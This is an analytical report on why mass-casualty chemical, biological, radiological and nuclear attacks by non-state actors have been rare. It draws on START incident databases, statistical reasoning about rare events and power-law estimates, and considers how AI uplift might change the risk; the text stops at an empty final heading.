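# Does the rarity of past mass-casualty attacks show that defences work, or that attackers lacked capability?

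## What the question asks, and the explanations on offer

Since the 1990s, governments and terrorism researchers have feared that a small group, or even one person, might kill many people with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Two events did much to spread this fear. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed about a dozen people, and in the autumn of 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. As of December 2026, no non-state actor (a person or group not directed by a government) has killed 1,000 people in a confirmed chemical or biological attack. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a University of Maryland database that records 546 known deaths from all CBRN attacks by terrorists and insurgents since 1990.

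Forecasts have predicted more attacks than occurred. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018), a Harvard political scientist, recalls predicting in 2004 that terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years. Allison bet $51 against colleagues' $49 on this prediction and lost, then gave much the same odds for the decade ending in 2024, which also passed without a nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use* (2003) described a widespread belief that chemical and biological attacks were becoming more likely, although terrorists had rarely used such weapons and had caused few casualties with them.

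The warnings of 2026 concern artificial intelligence. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reports that the head of Britain's domestic security service said in October that AI could change the biological threat. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher as saying that the information an AI system uses to make a vaccine can also be used to create a bioweapon. To judge these warnings, a risk assessor needs to know why many earlier ones did not come true.

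### What counts as an attack

CBRN is a label for materials and weapons of any size, including a jar of home-made poison. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, object to calling every such weapon a weapon of mass destruction. They keep that term for weapons whose effects exceed those of all but the largest conventional attacks, a test that only nuclear weapons always meet. This report defines a mass-casualty attack as one that kills at least 1,000 people, whatever the weapon, which is a cruder test but easier to check. A few terrorists have killed that many without CBRN weapons, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did with airliners, so the puzzle is why such attacks with CBRN weapons are rare.

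Whether a forecast proves correct can depend on which attacks count. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50% likelihood of a CBRN attack over the next five years. Taken literally, such an attack had happened by 2007, when al-Qaeda in Iraq was adding chlorine to vehicle bombs, but the experts are unlikely to have had this in mind.

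The only case above the threshold is the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. Ackerman and Jacome list it as possible sabotage but stress that intent is in doubt, and most accounts treat it as an industrial accident. Without it, the base rate (how often something has happened in the past, used as a starting point for a forecast) is zero, which is hard to forecast from.

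### Four explanations

Mass-casualty attacks may be rare because hardly anyone attempts them. Forest (2012), in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, observes that of the hundreds of terrorist groups of the past century, only a handful used weapons of mass destruction or tried to. Forest writes that a calculating group would avoid them because it might lose the sympathisers who shelter and fund it, and would give a government reason to destroy it. A movement that hopes to rule a territory one day, like the FARC in Colombia, would also have reason not to poison it. Hoffman (2000), in *New and Continuing Forms of Terrorism*, finds the same idea in the 1970s, when analysts at the RAND Corporation and the historian Walter Laqueur thought that terrorists' aims did not call for killing on this scale.

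The biosecurity professionals Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* add a more practical point, that biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a virus. A gun or a bomb is cheaper and more predictable for almost any purpose, so people who consider exotic weapons tend to end up with ordinary ones, a switch called substitution.

Another explanation is that perhaps people do try but lack the ability. Ackerman and Jacome lean towards this view, judging that a true weapon of mass destruction is out of reach for non-state actors in all but a few scenarios. Binder, who runs the Maryland database, finds that the people in it generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. Part of what they lack is tacit knowledge, which comes with practice and which a written protocol does not convey. Forest notes that groups also struggle to recruit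 competent specialists and often cannot test a weapon before using it. Allison emphasises organisation, calling it the terrorists' "Achilles' heel", because the United States has many enemies and many exposed targets, but few plotters have the operational skill of the man who planned the 2001 hijackings.

The third possibility is that defences work. Allison makes a substantial case for this, based on nuclear weapons. American forces and their allies killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leadership after 2001 and destroyed its training camps. Governments removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries, and shut down or converted over 50 civilian research reactors. The case may be weaker for chemical and biological weapons. No known terrorist group could realistically make its own bomb-grade material, as Ackerman and Jacome point out, so guarding the existing stock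 does much to prevent a nuclear attack. Many dangerous chemicals, however, have lawful uses, and there is no comparable stock to lock up.

The remaining explanation is luck. The subtitle of Allison's article asks whether the world beat the odds or changed them, and Allison does not abandon the 2004 estimate because of one decade without the predicted attack. If a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, one tail proves very little. Two decades have now passed without the attack, but the same coin would land tails twice in a row about one time in four.

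Luck can also play a part in the other explanations. In a 2024 talk, Binder drew attention to the high proportion of plots that came to light through chance encounters with the police. The talk is summarised in *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, from START, the Maryland research consortium that keeps the database. Interdiction means the stopping of a plot by police, intelligence services or other authorities, so it includes cases where a patrol finds a plot by chance, even though the patrol might not do so again. Binder cautioned that public reports probably understate how often surveillance led the police to a plot.

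Few of these writers rely on a single explanation. Forest sorts groups by the strength of their practical and strategic constraints, and places the majority of the groups that most worried American officials in the category where both are high. These groups would have had trouble building the weapon and had good reasons not to want it. Ackerman and Jacome stress capability, but they also write that the world has been "fortunate" that motive, capability and opportunity have not yet aligned. The political scientist Mueller (2005) would find the rarity of attacks less puzzling, since *Simplicity and Spook* argues that exaggerating foreign threats has been common since at least 1945. Such exaggeration may well explain the warnings, but it does not show which obstacle kept the attacks from happening.

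### A model with three factors

A short formula keeps the explanations apart:

*expected attacks per year = attempt rate × chance that an attempt yields a working weapon × chance that nobody stops it*

The attempt rate is the number of serious efforts at a mass-casualty attack that begin in a year. We specify "serious" because a man who downloads a manual and loses interest should not count the same as a funded programme. A working weapon is one that could kill 1,000 people. The police may well intervene before anyone finds out whether the weapon works, so the middle term is best read as the chance that the attempt would produce a working weapon if the authorities left it alone.

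The history of attacks is direct evidence only about the product of the three numbers, and very different numbers can give the same product. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. The last column assumes that AI makes a working weapon ten times as likely, up to a maximum probability of 1, and leaves the other two numbers unchanged.

| Imagined world | Attempts per year | Chance the weapon works | Chance nobody stops it | Attacks per year | Attacks per year with AI |
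|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability is scarce | 2 | 1% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Few people try | 0.025 | 80% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Defences are strong | 2 | 50% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

All three worlds start with one expected attack a century, so each would most likely have gone three decades without one. An assessor who counted only completed attacks could not tell the worlds apart. Failed and abandoned plots might distinguish them, because a world with two serious attempts a year leaves many more traces than a world with one attempt in forty years.

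Luck has no column because it concerns the product: it would mean that the true rate of attacks is higher than their past rarity suggests. Even if one attack were expected every twenty years, the chance of thirty years without one would be a little more than a fifth.

Other analysts break the problem into different factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks attempted in a year by the probability that an attacker completes every stage and by the expected harm. Righetti uses six parameters to estimate deaths per year from a narrower danger, epidemics that a lone attacker or a very small group starts on purpose. The three-factor version has no term for harm and uses the 1,000-death threshold instead, so it counts an attack that kills 1,000 people the same as a pandemic that kills millions.

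### Why the answer matters for AI

In the table, the same improvement in AI raises the rate of attacks in the first world from one a century to one a decade, but barely changes the rate in the second. This is the practical reason for asking why attacks have been rare. The bottleneck is the obstacle that currently does most to keep them rare, and AI's effect on the risk depends heavily on what that obstacle is.

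If attacks have been rare because attackers lacked knowledge, then past safety depended on good technical advice being hard to get, and AI makes expert advice easier to get. Researchers are now running experiments to try to measure this effect, called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. On this explanation, the rarity of past attacks offers little reassurance, because the record comes from a time when such advice was still hard to get. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

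If few people want such a weapon, advice on making one changes much less. Olvera goes further and argues that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so a biological weapon is no more attractive relative to them than before. This argument holds for attackers choosing a tool for a purpose, but it applies less to the apocalyptic cult in Forest's account, whose purpose requires as many deaths as possible.

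Strong defences might also remain effective when advice is easy to get, because a chatbot does not open a locked store or stop a police investigation. But one of the three AI capabilities that worry Righetti is help with planning an attack and avoiding detection, which could reduce the chance of being stopped. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also raises the possibility that automated laboratories will turn some physical obstacles into informational ones, which AI can more readily help overcome. A record of past attacks that ends before these developments would not show their effects.

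The explanations are harder to separate in practice than in a formula, partly because defences act on all three factors. The threat of retaliation lowers the attempt rate. Controls on the sale of materials can leave a group unable to build what it wants, and an outsider studying the failed plot would probably conclude that the group lacked capability. The need for secrecy also limits capability, since a group in hiding cannot advertise for chemists or run open trials. The two explanations therefore partly overlap, because some attackers were incapable as a result of the defences. The distinction still matters for AI, which might now supply the advice that some plotters lacked, while those who lacked materials would still have to find them.

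*Going Viral*, an analysis of what COVID-19 implied for bioterrorism, cautions that ability and motive are not independent in practice. Forest describes one link between them. Complicated plots fail more often and planners dislike failure, so a difficult weapon puts people off before they begin. In 2012 Forest left open whether easier weapons would bring more attempts, though the article argues that the growing availability of components had not led to a meaningful rise in attacks or plots, so something other than difficulty must have been holding groups back. That does not necessarily follow, because components are of no use to a group with nobody who can handle them. Righetti's model assumes that easier weapons would bring more attempts, at least among people without advanced training in biology. In the scenario where AI gives strong help with laboratory work and planning, Righetti raises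 the share of these people who could make a dangerous virus and doubles the share of capable people who would try.

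## Counting attacks, attempts and abandoned plots

Telling these explanations apart requires a list that includes plots. When START first looked for one, the existing lists either covered very little or recorded too few details to analyse. Most also treated all sources as equally reliable and made little effort to check that an incident had happened, according to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*. START therefore built its own list, which *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Later editions have extended it to 2024.

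### What gets into a database

START's database includes an event if it was intentional, it involved violence or a plan or threat of violence, and the people responsible acted independently of any state. A group that received weapons training from a government still qualifies if the government did not direct the operation. The motive must also be ideological, so poisoning a relative for money does not count. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an early description of the data, explains that the events range from plots to the actual use of an agent.

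Coders record the weapon that the plotters intended to use, even if they ended up with a different one. An edition covering 1990 to 2020 lists 14 events under the nerve agent VX, but the plotters in some of them may never have had any.

The builders also graded their sources to try to quantify their confidence that each event had occurred as reported. In *Speaking Truth to Sources*, Ackerman and Pinson (2022) explain that they did this because many of the reported incidents were controversial and they expected governments to base security policy on the data. The grades make the database more useful than a collection of press cuttings, but they can only be as good as the public evidence.

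START also maintains the much larger Global Terrorism Database, which covers over 200,000 terrorist incidents of every kind since 1970. According to *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry*, an incident must be intentional, involve violence or an immediate threat of violence, and be carried out by non-state actors. It must also meet two of three further conditions: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal; it is intended to coerce or send a message to a wider audience; or it falls outside legitimate warfare. The database leaves out plots that never reached an attempt, so it can show how often terrorists used these weapons but gives little indication of how often they considered them.

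The organisations collecting its data have also changed over the years. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), START finished digitising a set of handwritten records in 2005, another centre recorded the attacks from January 1998 to March 2008, and a third organisation then took over. A jump in recorded attacks between two years might therefore reflect a change in who collected the data as well as a change in the threat.

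### What the 593 events were

Binder's January 2025 report counts 593 events in 65 countries from 1990 to 2024. Of these events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The other 309 stopped earlier, including 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, some in favour of conventional weapons.

More than three quarters of all events involved a chemical agent and 22% a biological one, with some plotters exploring both. Only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempts used a biological agent. About half of the chemical events therefore got as far as an attempt, compared with about a fifth of the biological ones. Biological plots may stop early because the work is hard, because the police take them more seriously, or because more of the plotters were never likely to act. The totals cannot show which of these matters most.

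Even the figure of 28 overstates terrorists' experience with disease. About half of the biological events involved a toxin, a poison made by a living organism, such as ricin from castor beans. A toxin can kill the person exposed to it but does not spread from one victim to the next. All biological attacks and attempts since 2011 have used only toxins. The database's last thirteen years therefore contain no attempt to cause an epidemic with an engineered or stolen pathogen, which is the danger that most worries people who write about AI and biology.

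Most of the attacks killed nobody, according to public evidence. Binder counts 65 attacks with deaths from the agent and 159 with injuries. Besides the 546 known deaths, START counts at least 5,845 injuries over the whole period. The true figures are probably higher, because public information was insufficient to establish the number of deaths in 28 attacks and the number of injuries in 38.

The 284 attacks over 35 years average about eight a year. That average is the wrong attempt rate for the three-factor formula, because many of these attacks were never meant to kill 1,000 people. Anti-abortion militants, for example, account for 22 events, all of them attacks. Many of these probably involved butyric acid, a foul-smelling liquid that appears in 26 events in the edition to 2020. The Global Terrorism Database is similarly mixed. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the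 Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019) reports 292 chemical incidents, of which 23% involved corrosives and 12% tear gas or mace. An assessor who treated all of these as attempts at mass killing would count hundreds of failures in a row and attribute them to incompetence or policing, when a good deal of the explanation is that many of the attackers were not trying to kill on that scale.

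### Why the death counts disagree

The total of 546 deaths is much lower than some other published figures, including one from the same database. A team of medical researchers analysed the edition that runs to 2020 and reported 980 deaths in 565 events. Binder's edition covers four more years and 28 more events but records 434 fewer deaths.

The most likely reason is that the two totals measure different things. Binder counts people who died from the effects of the agent, while the medical team added up "total fatalities". In al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombings, the explosion could kill people whom the gas never reached, and a total of all fatalities would include them. The injury figures are consistent with this explanation. The medical team counted 7,649 injuries against Binder's minimum of 5,845, and its highest average, about 47 per event, is in Iraq. START also revised its coding rules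 and records between the two editions, which may explain part of the gap. Neither analysis reconciles the figures. Binder's total is the better measure of what the weapons themselves have done.

The Global Terrorism Database gives different totals again. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) reports 390 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents in the database from 1970 to 2018, with 930 deaths. Chemical attacks caused 921 of those deaths, and 31 biological attacks caused the other nine. Fewer than 0.3% of all terrorist attacks in those years involved CBRN weapons.

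| Analysis | Data | Years | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | START's event database | 1990–2024 | 593, including plots | 546, from the agent only | at least 5,845 |
| Medical team | Earlier edition of the same | 1990–2020 | 565, including plots | 980 | 7,649 |
| Tin and colleagues | Global Terrorism Database, all CBRN | 1970–2018 | 390 | 930 | 14,167 |
| Santos and colleagues | Global Terrorism Database, chemical only | 1970–2015 | 292 | about 2,000 | about 15,000 |

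The last row is calculated from the averages that Santos and colleagues report, seven deaths and 51 injuries per incident. Its death toll is oddly high, at twice what Tin and colleagues found in the same database, even though Santos and colleagues covered a shorter period and only chemical weapons. Most of the excess comes from nerve gas. Santos and colleagues found about six nerve gas incidents with an average of 224 deaths, or some 1,350 in all. The Tokyo subway attack killed about a dozen people, so the other five must include at least one far deadlier incident.

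The entry is probably the sarin attack of August 2013 on Ghouta, outside Damascus, which killed hundreds of people, or well over 1,000 by some estimates. Santos and colleagues cite a 2013 Médecins Sans Frontières report on thousands of Syrian patients with neurotoxic symptoms. Western governments held the Syrian state responsible and the Syrian government blamed rebels, which may explain why the attack appears in a collection of non-state violence. Tin and colleagues excluded ambiguous events, which would have removed it. If this is right, one doubtful entry accounts for more than half of the deaths in a 46-year series and is the only one anywhere near the 1,000-death threshold. An assessor who took the average at face value would think that terrorists with nerve gas typically kill hundreds.

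Counts of the injured are even less reliable. Tin and colleagues attribute 5,500 injuries to the Tokyo attack, nearly as many as Binder's minimum for all attacks since 1990 combined. This suggests that the two databases use different standards for who counts as injured.

### A few groups and wars

The yearly counts rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally fallen since about 2000. The last year with more than ten events of any type was 2017. The number of attacks varies around this trend much more than the number of plots that did not become attacks.

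Binder traces the jumps to particular organisations. Aum Shinrikyo caused the surge in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq the one in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, the one from 2014 to 2017. A smaller rise in 2010 came mostly from Afghanistan, which had nine of that year's 12 attacks. The tall bar for 1998 is a reporting artefact, since the Chinese government announced 22 events by a single group that year and only two others in the entire period.

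The 284 attacks therefore reflect far fewer than 284 independent decisions to use such a weapon. Once a group has a method and a supply, it can attack repeatedly, and when it loses its territory or its leaders, its attacks all stop. The number of groups that took up such weapons is much smaller than the number of attacks, and it matters more for a forecast.

War matters as much as ideology. At least 122 of the 284 attacks (43%) took place amid an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan, Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Colombia. Every attack recorded since 2021 occurred in Ukraine or Russia. Binder argues that researchers have for decades wrongly grouped insurgents with terrorists. Large insurgent groups often have more resources than terrorists and a more stable place to work. Their use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years, but they have shown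 very little serious interest in biological weapons.

Excluding insurgencies leaves 162 attacks, including Aum's, or fewer than five a year worldwide. This lower figure is more relevant to assessing the threat from a small cell or a lone attacker in a country at peace. The insurgent cases are more relevant to the threat from armed movements that already hold territory and employ specialists, and AI might help such movements in different ways.

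By ideology, Islamist groups and individuals account for the largest share, with 199 events and 70 attacks, followed by ethnonationalists, with 126 events and 56 attacks. Right-wing extremists have 22 events but only two attacks. Binder's table labels the ratio of attacks to events "success", but this counts any attempted attack as a success, even if no one is harmed. The ratio also depends on how cases are discovered. Where the ideology is unknown, three quarters of the events are attacks. This is to be expected, because an attack can be discovered without knowing who carried it out, while plots usually come to light only when the plotters are identified.

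The Global Terrorism Database shows a similar recent fall. In *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025) found that chemical incidents peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to three to five a year by 2020 and 2021. They fit a steep downward line to the years from 2016, but a line that starts at the peak of a series will almost always slope down. Nearly half of the incidents they found in the Middle East and North Africa over five decades happened in 2016 and 2017, at the height of the war against the Islamic State. They suggest that better intelligence work and international pressure on terrorist groups may have caused the decline, but they test neither explanation. The two databases' agreement is also weaker evidence of a decline than it seems, because START maintains both and both rely on public reports.

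### Criminals with the same weapons

Requiring an ideological motive excludes many of the people an assessor would want to know about. While collecting data on individual attackers, START's team kept finding purely criminal cases with many deaths or injuries, and it began a separate database for them. The trial version holds 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, of which 48 were attacks or attempts. They caused 64 deaths and at least 3,180 injuries. That is more than half as many injuries as the main database records, from roughly a decade of cases.

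Individuals working alone carried out 87% of these events. Some meant to punish an employer or a business rival by harming the public. Binder notes that the larger casualty counts were not always intended; some resulted from indifference or from ignorance of what the substance would do. Every biological case involved a toxin, most often ricin.

START's database of attackers, which reaches back to 1932 and includes criminals, lists twelve individuals who each carried out a plot that killed five or more people. All twelve had criminal motives, and few seem to have had an advanced education. They killed 203 people in total, more than the 64 deaths in the criminal event database because the period is much longer. The average was about 17 deaths each, roughly one-sixtieth of the threshold for a mass-casualty attack.

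These cases are evidence that individuals as well as organised groups can kill with such materials, but they are weaker evidence on whether an individual could kill 1,000 people. Binder finds that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and has occurred only in crimes involving insiders, people with legitimate access through their jobs. An assessor who read only the terrorism data could therefore miss the cases in which somebody had the skill.

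The division between the two databases is not clear-cut. Four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012 were clearly criminal, so the main database leaves them out, although many readers would call an attack on a president terrorism. But it includes 43 events of suspected criminal origin whose target or setting hinted at ideology.

### What stays out of the record

START works only from public material, without restricted government documents or interviews with investigators. Its data therefore omit plots that intelligence services broke up and kept secret, as well as plots that someone dropped without telling anyone. Binder thinks a significant number of people who carried out conventional attacks may have first looked into CBRN weapons, though nobody has shown this.

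Even public cases can take years to surface. The edition covering events to 2024 lists 76 more than the edition to 2017. No year after 2017 had more than ten events, so the seven later years account for at most 70 of these, and the team must have added at least six older cases. Recent years may therefore have had more events than the current count shows, and part of the decline since 2017 could disappear as trials end and files are released.

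Openness also varies by country. The United States has 21% of all events and 35% of the individual attackers in START's data. Binder thinks this more likely reflects the relative transparency of American courts than an unusual number of American plotters. The proportion of events that were attacks rather than plots fits this explanation. Attacks made up 49 of 125 events in the United States and at most nine of 31 in the United Kingdom, but 42 of 52 in Iraq and 23 of 24 in China. American and British police may stop more plots, but a foiled plot in Iraq is also much less likely to end in a public trial that researchers can read about. A comparison of how well countries prevent attacks would have to separate these two effects, which is not possible with this database.

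Two American cases from the autumn of 2026 show how hard it can be to classify cases. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reports a federal indictment for possession of a toxin. Whether such a case counts as terrorism or ordinary crime depends on motive, which a possession charge need not reveal. In September the FBI arrested a Pennsylvania man over what ABC News' *21-year-old Pennsylvania man arrested in alleged ISIS-inspired firearm plot* (2026) describes as a plan to use guns. According to The Yeshiva World's *TERROR PLOT FOILED* (2026), investigators say he had also discussed poisoning food at Jewish events with ricin or cyanide, though the charges concern firearms and terrorism. A coder could reasonably enter this as a CBRN plot, a conventional plot, or talk. Neither case is in Binder's figures, for which the team collected events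 only up to June 2024. In January 2026 START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* still listed its last update as 31 December 2024, so the public data cover very little of the period in which capable AI systems have been widely available.

Counts can also be too high, because officials may exaggerate a plot when they announce an arrest, and a government at war has reason to accuse its enemies of using poison. Grading the sources reduces this problem but does not remove it, because for many plots the only public account comes from the authorities who stopped them.

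Secrecy distorts some counts more than others. A government can conceal a failed plot for decades, but nobody could conceal a chemical attack that killed 1,000 people. A biological attack might escape notice if doctors took it for a natural outbreak, which is the main reason for any doubt that the number of mass-casualty attacks is zero. Nearly all the missing cases must therefore be failures, and each serious one would raise the attempt rate without adding a mass-casualty attack. The more of these failures there are, the less a shortage of people willing to try can explain the rarity of mass-casualty attacks, and the more of it must be due to attackers' lack of ability, defences or luck.

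## What a short record can and cannot prove

There have been no confirmed mass-casualty attacks with CBRN weapons, which gives some information about how often to expect them. By the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in n years, the highest yearly rate reasonably consistent with that record is about 3/n. If attacks occur at random at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches about 3. At any rate above 3/n, the chance of n years without an attack would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound.

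START's database covers the 35 years from 1990 to 2024, so the bound is 3/35, or about 8.6% a year. At that rate, a mass-casualty attack would occur roughly every twelve years, and the chance of at least one in any given decade would be 58%. An assessor relying only on the absence of attacks would need 300 years without one to show that they happen less than once a century.

The bound is a worst case, and much lower rates fit the record better. For a single best guess, some analysts use a rule from the mathematician Laplace. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study by a group of scientists for the US Department of Defense, explains it with an urn. If someone draws N white balls and knows nothing else about the contents, the chance that the next ball is also white is (N+1)/(N+2). If each quiet year counts as a white ball, the chance of an attack in the year after 35 quiet ones would be 1/37,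 or 2.7%. But the rule assumes that every yearly probability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible at the outset. That assumption is unrealistic for attacks on this scale, so the 2.7% is probably too high.

Both figures also depend on when the count starts. The Global Terrorism Database goes back to 1970, and 55 years without a confirmed case would lower the bound to 5.5%. The rule assumes a constant rate, so the 1970s belong in the count only if terrorists then faced similar obstacles.

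### Three worlds with the same record

The table shows the three imagined worlds again, with what each would produce in 35 years. The figures are still invented, and those for the motive world have been changed slightly so that its weapons work half the time.

| World | Serious attempts per year | Chance the weapon works | Chance nobody stops it | Attacks per year | Chance of 35 quiet years | Attempts expected in 35 years | Attempts that nobody stops |
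|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 70% | 70 | 0.7 |
| Capability | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 70% | 70 | 35 |
| Motive | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 70% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The probability of 35 years without an attack is 70% in all three worlds, so an assessor who began by thinking the worlds equally likely should still think so afterwards. Another century without an attack would lower the upper bound on the attack rate but would not help tell the worlds apart.

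The last two columns, which count attempts, do differ.

### What failed attempts add

Suppose investigators establish that five serious attempts failed for technical reasons, with nobody interfering. In the capability world, an attempt left alone fails 99% of the time, so the chance that all five fail is 0.99^5, or 95%. In the other two worlds it fails half the time, so the chance is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Five failures are therefore about 30 times as likely in the capability world as in either of the others. An assessor who started with equal confidence in the three worlds would now put the capability world at 94%. One who started with it at only 10%, and split the rest evenly between the other two, would now put it at 77%.

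Each failure nearly doubles the odds in favour of the view that attackers lacked capability, so five failures favour it by about 30 to 1. A single working weapon would divide those odds by 50, more than cancelling the five failures. If police had stopped all five plots in an unbiased sample of serious attempts, that would favour the view that defences work by the same 30 to 1.

The number of unhindered attempts is also evidence. The defence and motive worlds would each produce fewer than one in 35 years on average, and the chance of five or more is below one in a thousand. The capability world would produce about 35. To reconcile that with finding only five, an assessor would have to conclude that most cases never came to light or that the true attempt rate is lower than two a year.

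This assumes that the cases are independent, which they may not be. If one group made all five attempts with the same staff and the same mistaken method, the failures share a cause and count as little more than one failure. The odds would then be about 2 to 1, or about 4 to 1 if there were two such groups. As with the attacks in START's database, the number of groups matters more than the number of incidents.

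The cases may also be a biased sample. Governments can hide foiled plots more easily than weapons that misfire in public, while prosecutors in open courts publicise plots that were never likely to produce a weapon. Both biases make it risky to compare the number of failed attempts with the number of foiled plots. They do not affect the 30 to 1 figure, which covers only attempts that nobody stopped.

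The label "nobody interfered" is also hard to apply, because controls on materials and the need for secrecy can cause technical failures. If they did so in two of the five cases, only three still fit the label, and the odds fall to about 8 to 1.

An average can also hide a few dangerous groups. Suppose 95% of serious attempts come from groups with no chance of success and 5% from groups with an even chance. Five attempts picked at random would all fail 88% of the time, compared with 95% in the capability world. With only five cases, the two situations would be hard to distinguish, even though each attempt is two and a half times as likely to produce a working weapon in the mixed one. The details of a failure therefore matter, especially how close the most capable group came.

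### Estimating large attacks from small ones

Another approach is to estimate the frequency of large attacks from the many small ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did this with 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007, most of which involved ordinary weapons. They wanted to know whether the attack on New York in September 2001, with 2,749 deaths in their data, was a freak event.

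Death tolls in terrorism have a heavy tail. Most attacks kill few people, but frequency falls slowly enough with size that enormous attacks are not negligible. Above ten deaths, the data fit a power law in which the probability of exactly x deaths is proportional to x^−2.4. The share of attacks with at least x deaths then falls as x^−1.4, so raising x tenfold makes such attacks about 25 times rarer.

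Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data. The largest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They resampled the remaining attacks thousands of times, fitted a curve to the tail of each sample, and used each curve to calculate the chance that a record of this length would include at least one attack as large as the one they had removed. The power law gave a chance of 30% or 35%, depending on how they chose the start of the tail. Two other curves gave 11% and 19%, and statistical tests could not establish which curve was right. All these probabilities are high enough that the size of the attack should not have been a great surprise, and data ending in 1998 gave similar results.

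The worst attack so far is therefore a poor guide to the worst one possible. With this power law, only about one in 630 of the attacks that kill ten or more people would kill at least 1,000, but those few would cause about a sixth of the deaths. A short record will often contain none of them and make the danger look smaller than it is. The 546 deaths in Binder's data could understate the danger for the same reason.

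But the method can't explain why large attacks are rare. Clauset and Woodard note that the data contain only attacks that occurred, so they already include the effect of past prevention. The result reflects attempts, ability and defences together, as the count of attacks does. They also note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size, so these weapons contribute little to the total.

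In 2009, JASON applied an earlier version of the same power law and put the chance of another attack on the scale of New York in the next decade at about 7%. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard gave 19–46% if deadly attacks continued at their 2007 level. The estimates differ mostly because JASON assumed about 240 deadly attacks a year, the average since 1968, while Clauset and Woodard assumed 2,000. When they assumed 400, their range fell to 4–12%. No single terrorist attack from 2012 to 2021 killed as many people as the one in New York. That was the more likely outcome under any of these assumptions, so it tests them only weakly.

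JASON's main objection is that the overall curve mixes many kinds of attack. A kind that has never occurred, such as a terrorist nuclear explosion, contributes no data but might still be more likely than the curve suggests. The same problem affects biological weapons. Chlorine bombs and ricin letters cannot start an epidemic, so their death tolls are weak evidence about a weapon that could. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, were more hopeful. They described the smoothness of the worldwide pattern as a puzzle and suggested that small attacks may support accurate estimates of large ones. That is plausible for bombs, because small and large bombings require much the same skills.

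JASON concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts events which have never happened. For bioterrorism, it suggested studying hoaxes, statements of intent, purchases of restricted materials, failed attempts and small attacks. Researchers could then test whether the more common of these events predict the less common ones before extrapolating further.

### Estimates that differ by a factor of millions

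Without a record to check their estimates against, experts disagree enormously about the probability of nuclear terrorism. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports yearly estimates ranging from one in three billion, citing Mueller, to more than one in two, citing Allison. The upper figure looks like a mistake, because Allison's 2004 forecast covered ten years, and an even chance over a decade is about 7% a year. Even with this correction, the highest estimate is about 200 million times the lowest.

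Part of the reason is that small disagreements about the odds at each step multiply. If a plot must get through twenty steps, with a one-in-three chance at each, its overall chance of success is about one in 3.5 billion. If the chance at each step is one in two, the overall chance is about one in a million. No evidence about past plots is precise enough to show whether the chance at every step is a third or a half.

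Downes and Hobbs also examine a model by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist. Bunn put the yearly chance that a terrorist group would try to buy nuclear material on the black market at 30%, and the chance that the attempt would succeed at 20%. He based these estimates on two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both failed to get the material, and he acknowledged this limitation. Two failures are consistent with a wide range of success rates. Even if each attempt had a 78% chance of success, both would fail about one time in twenty.

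Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", one with too little data for a meaningful probability, and consider numerical estimates of it misleading. They would use models to find out where experts disagree. Their caution is justified at the lower end of the range, since no attack-free record of realistic length could distinguish one in a million from one in three billion. They go too far at the upper end, because if the yearly chance were one in two, the odds against 35 years without an attack would be more than 30 billion to one. Allison's estimate of 7% a year is just below the 8.6% upper bound, so the record does not rule it out.

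### The forecasts that failed

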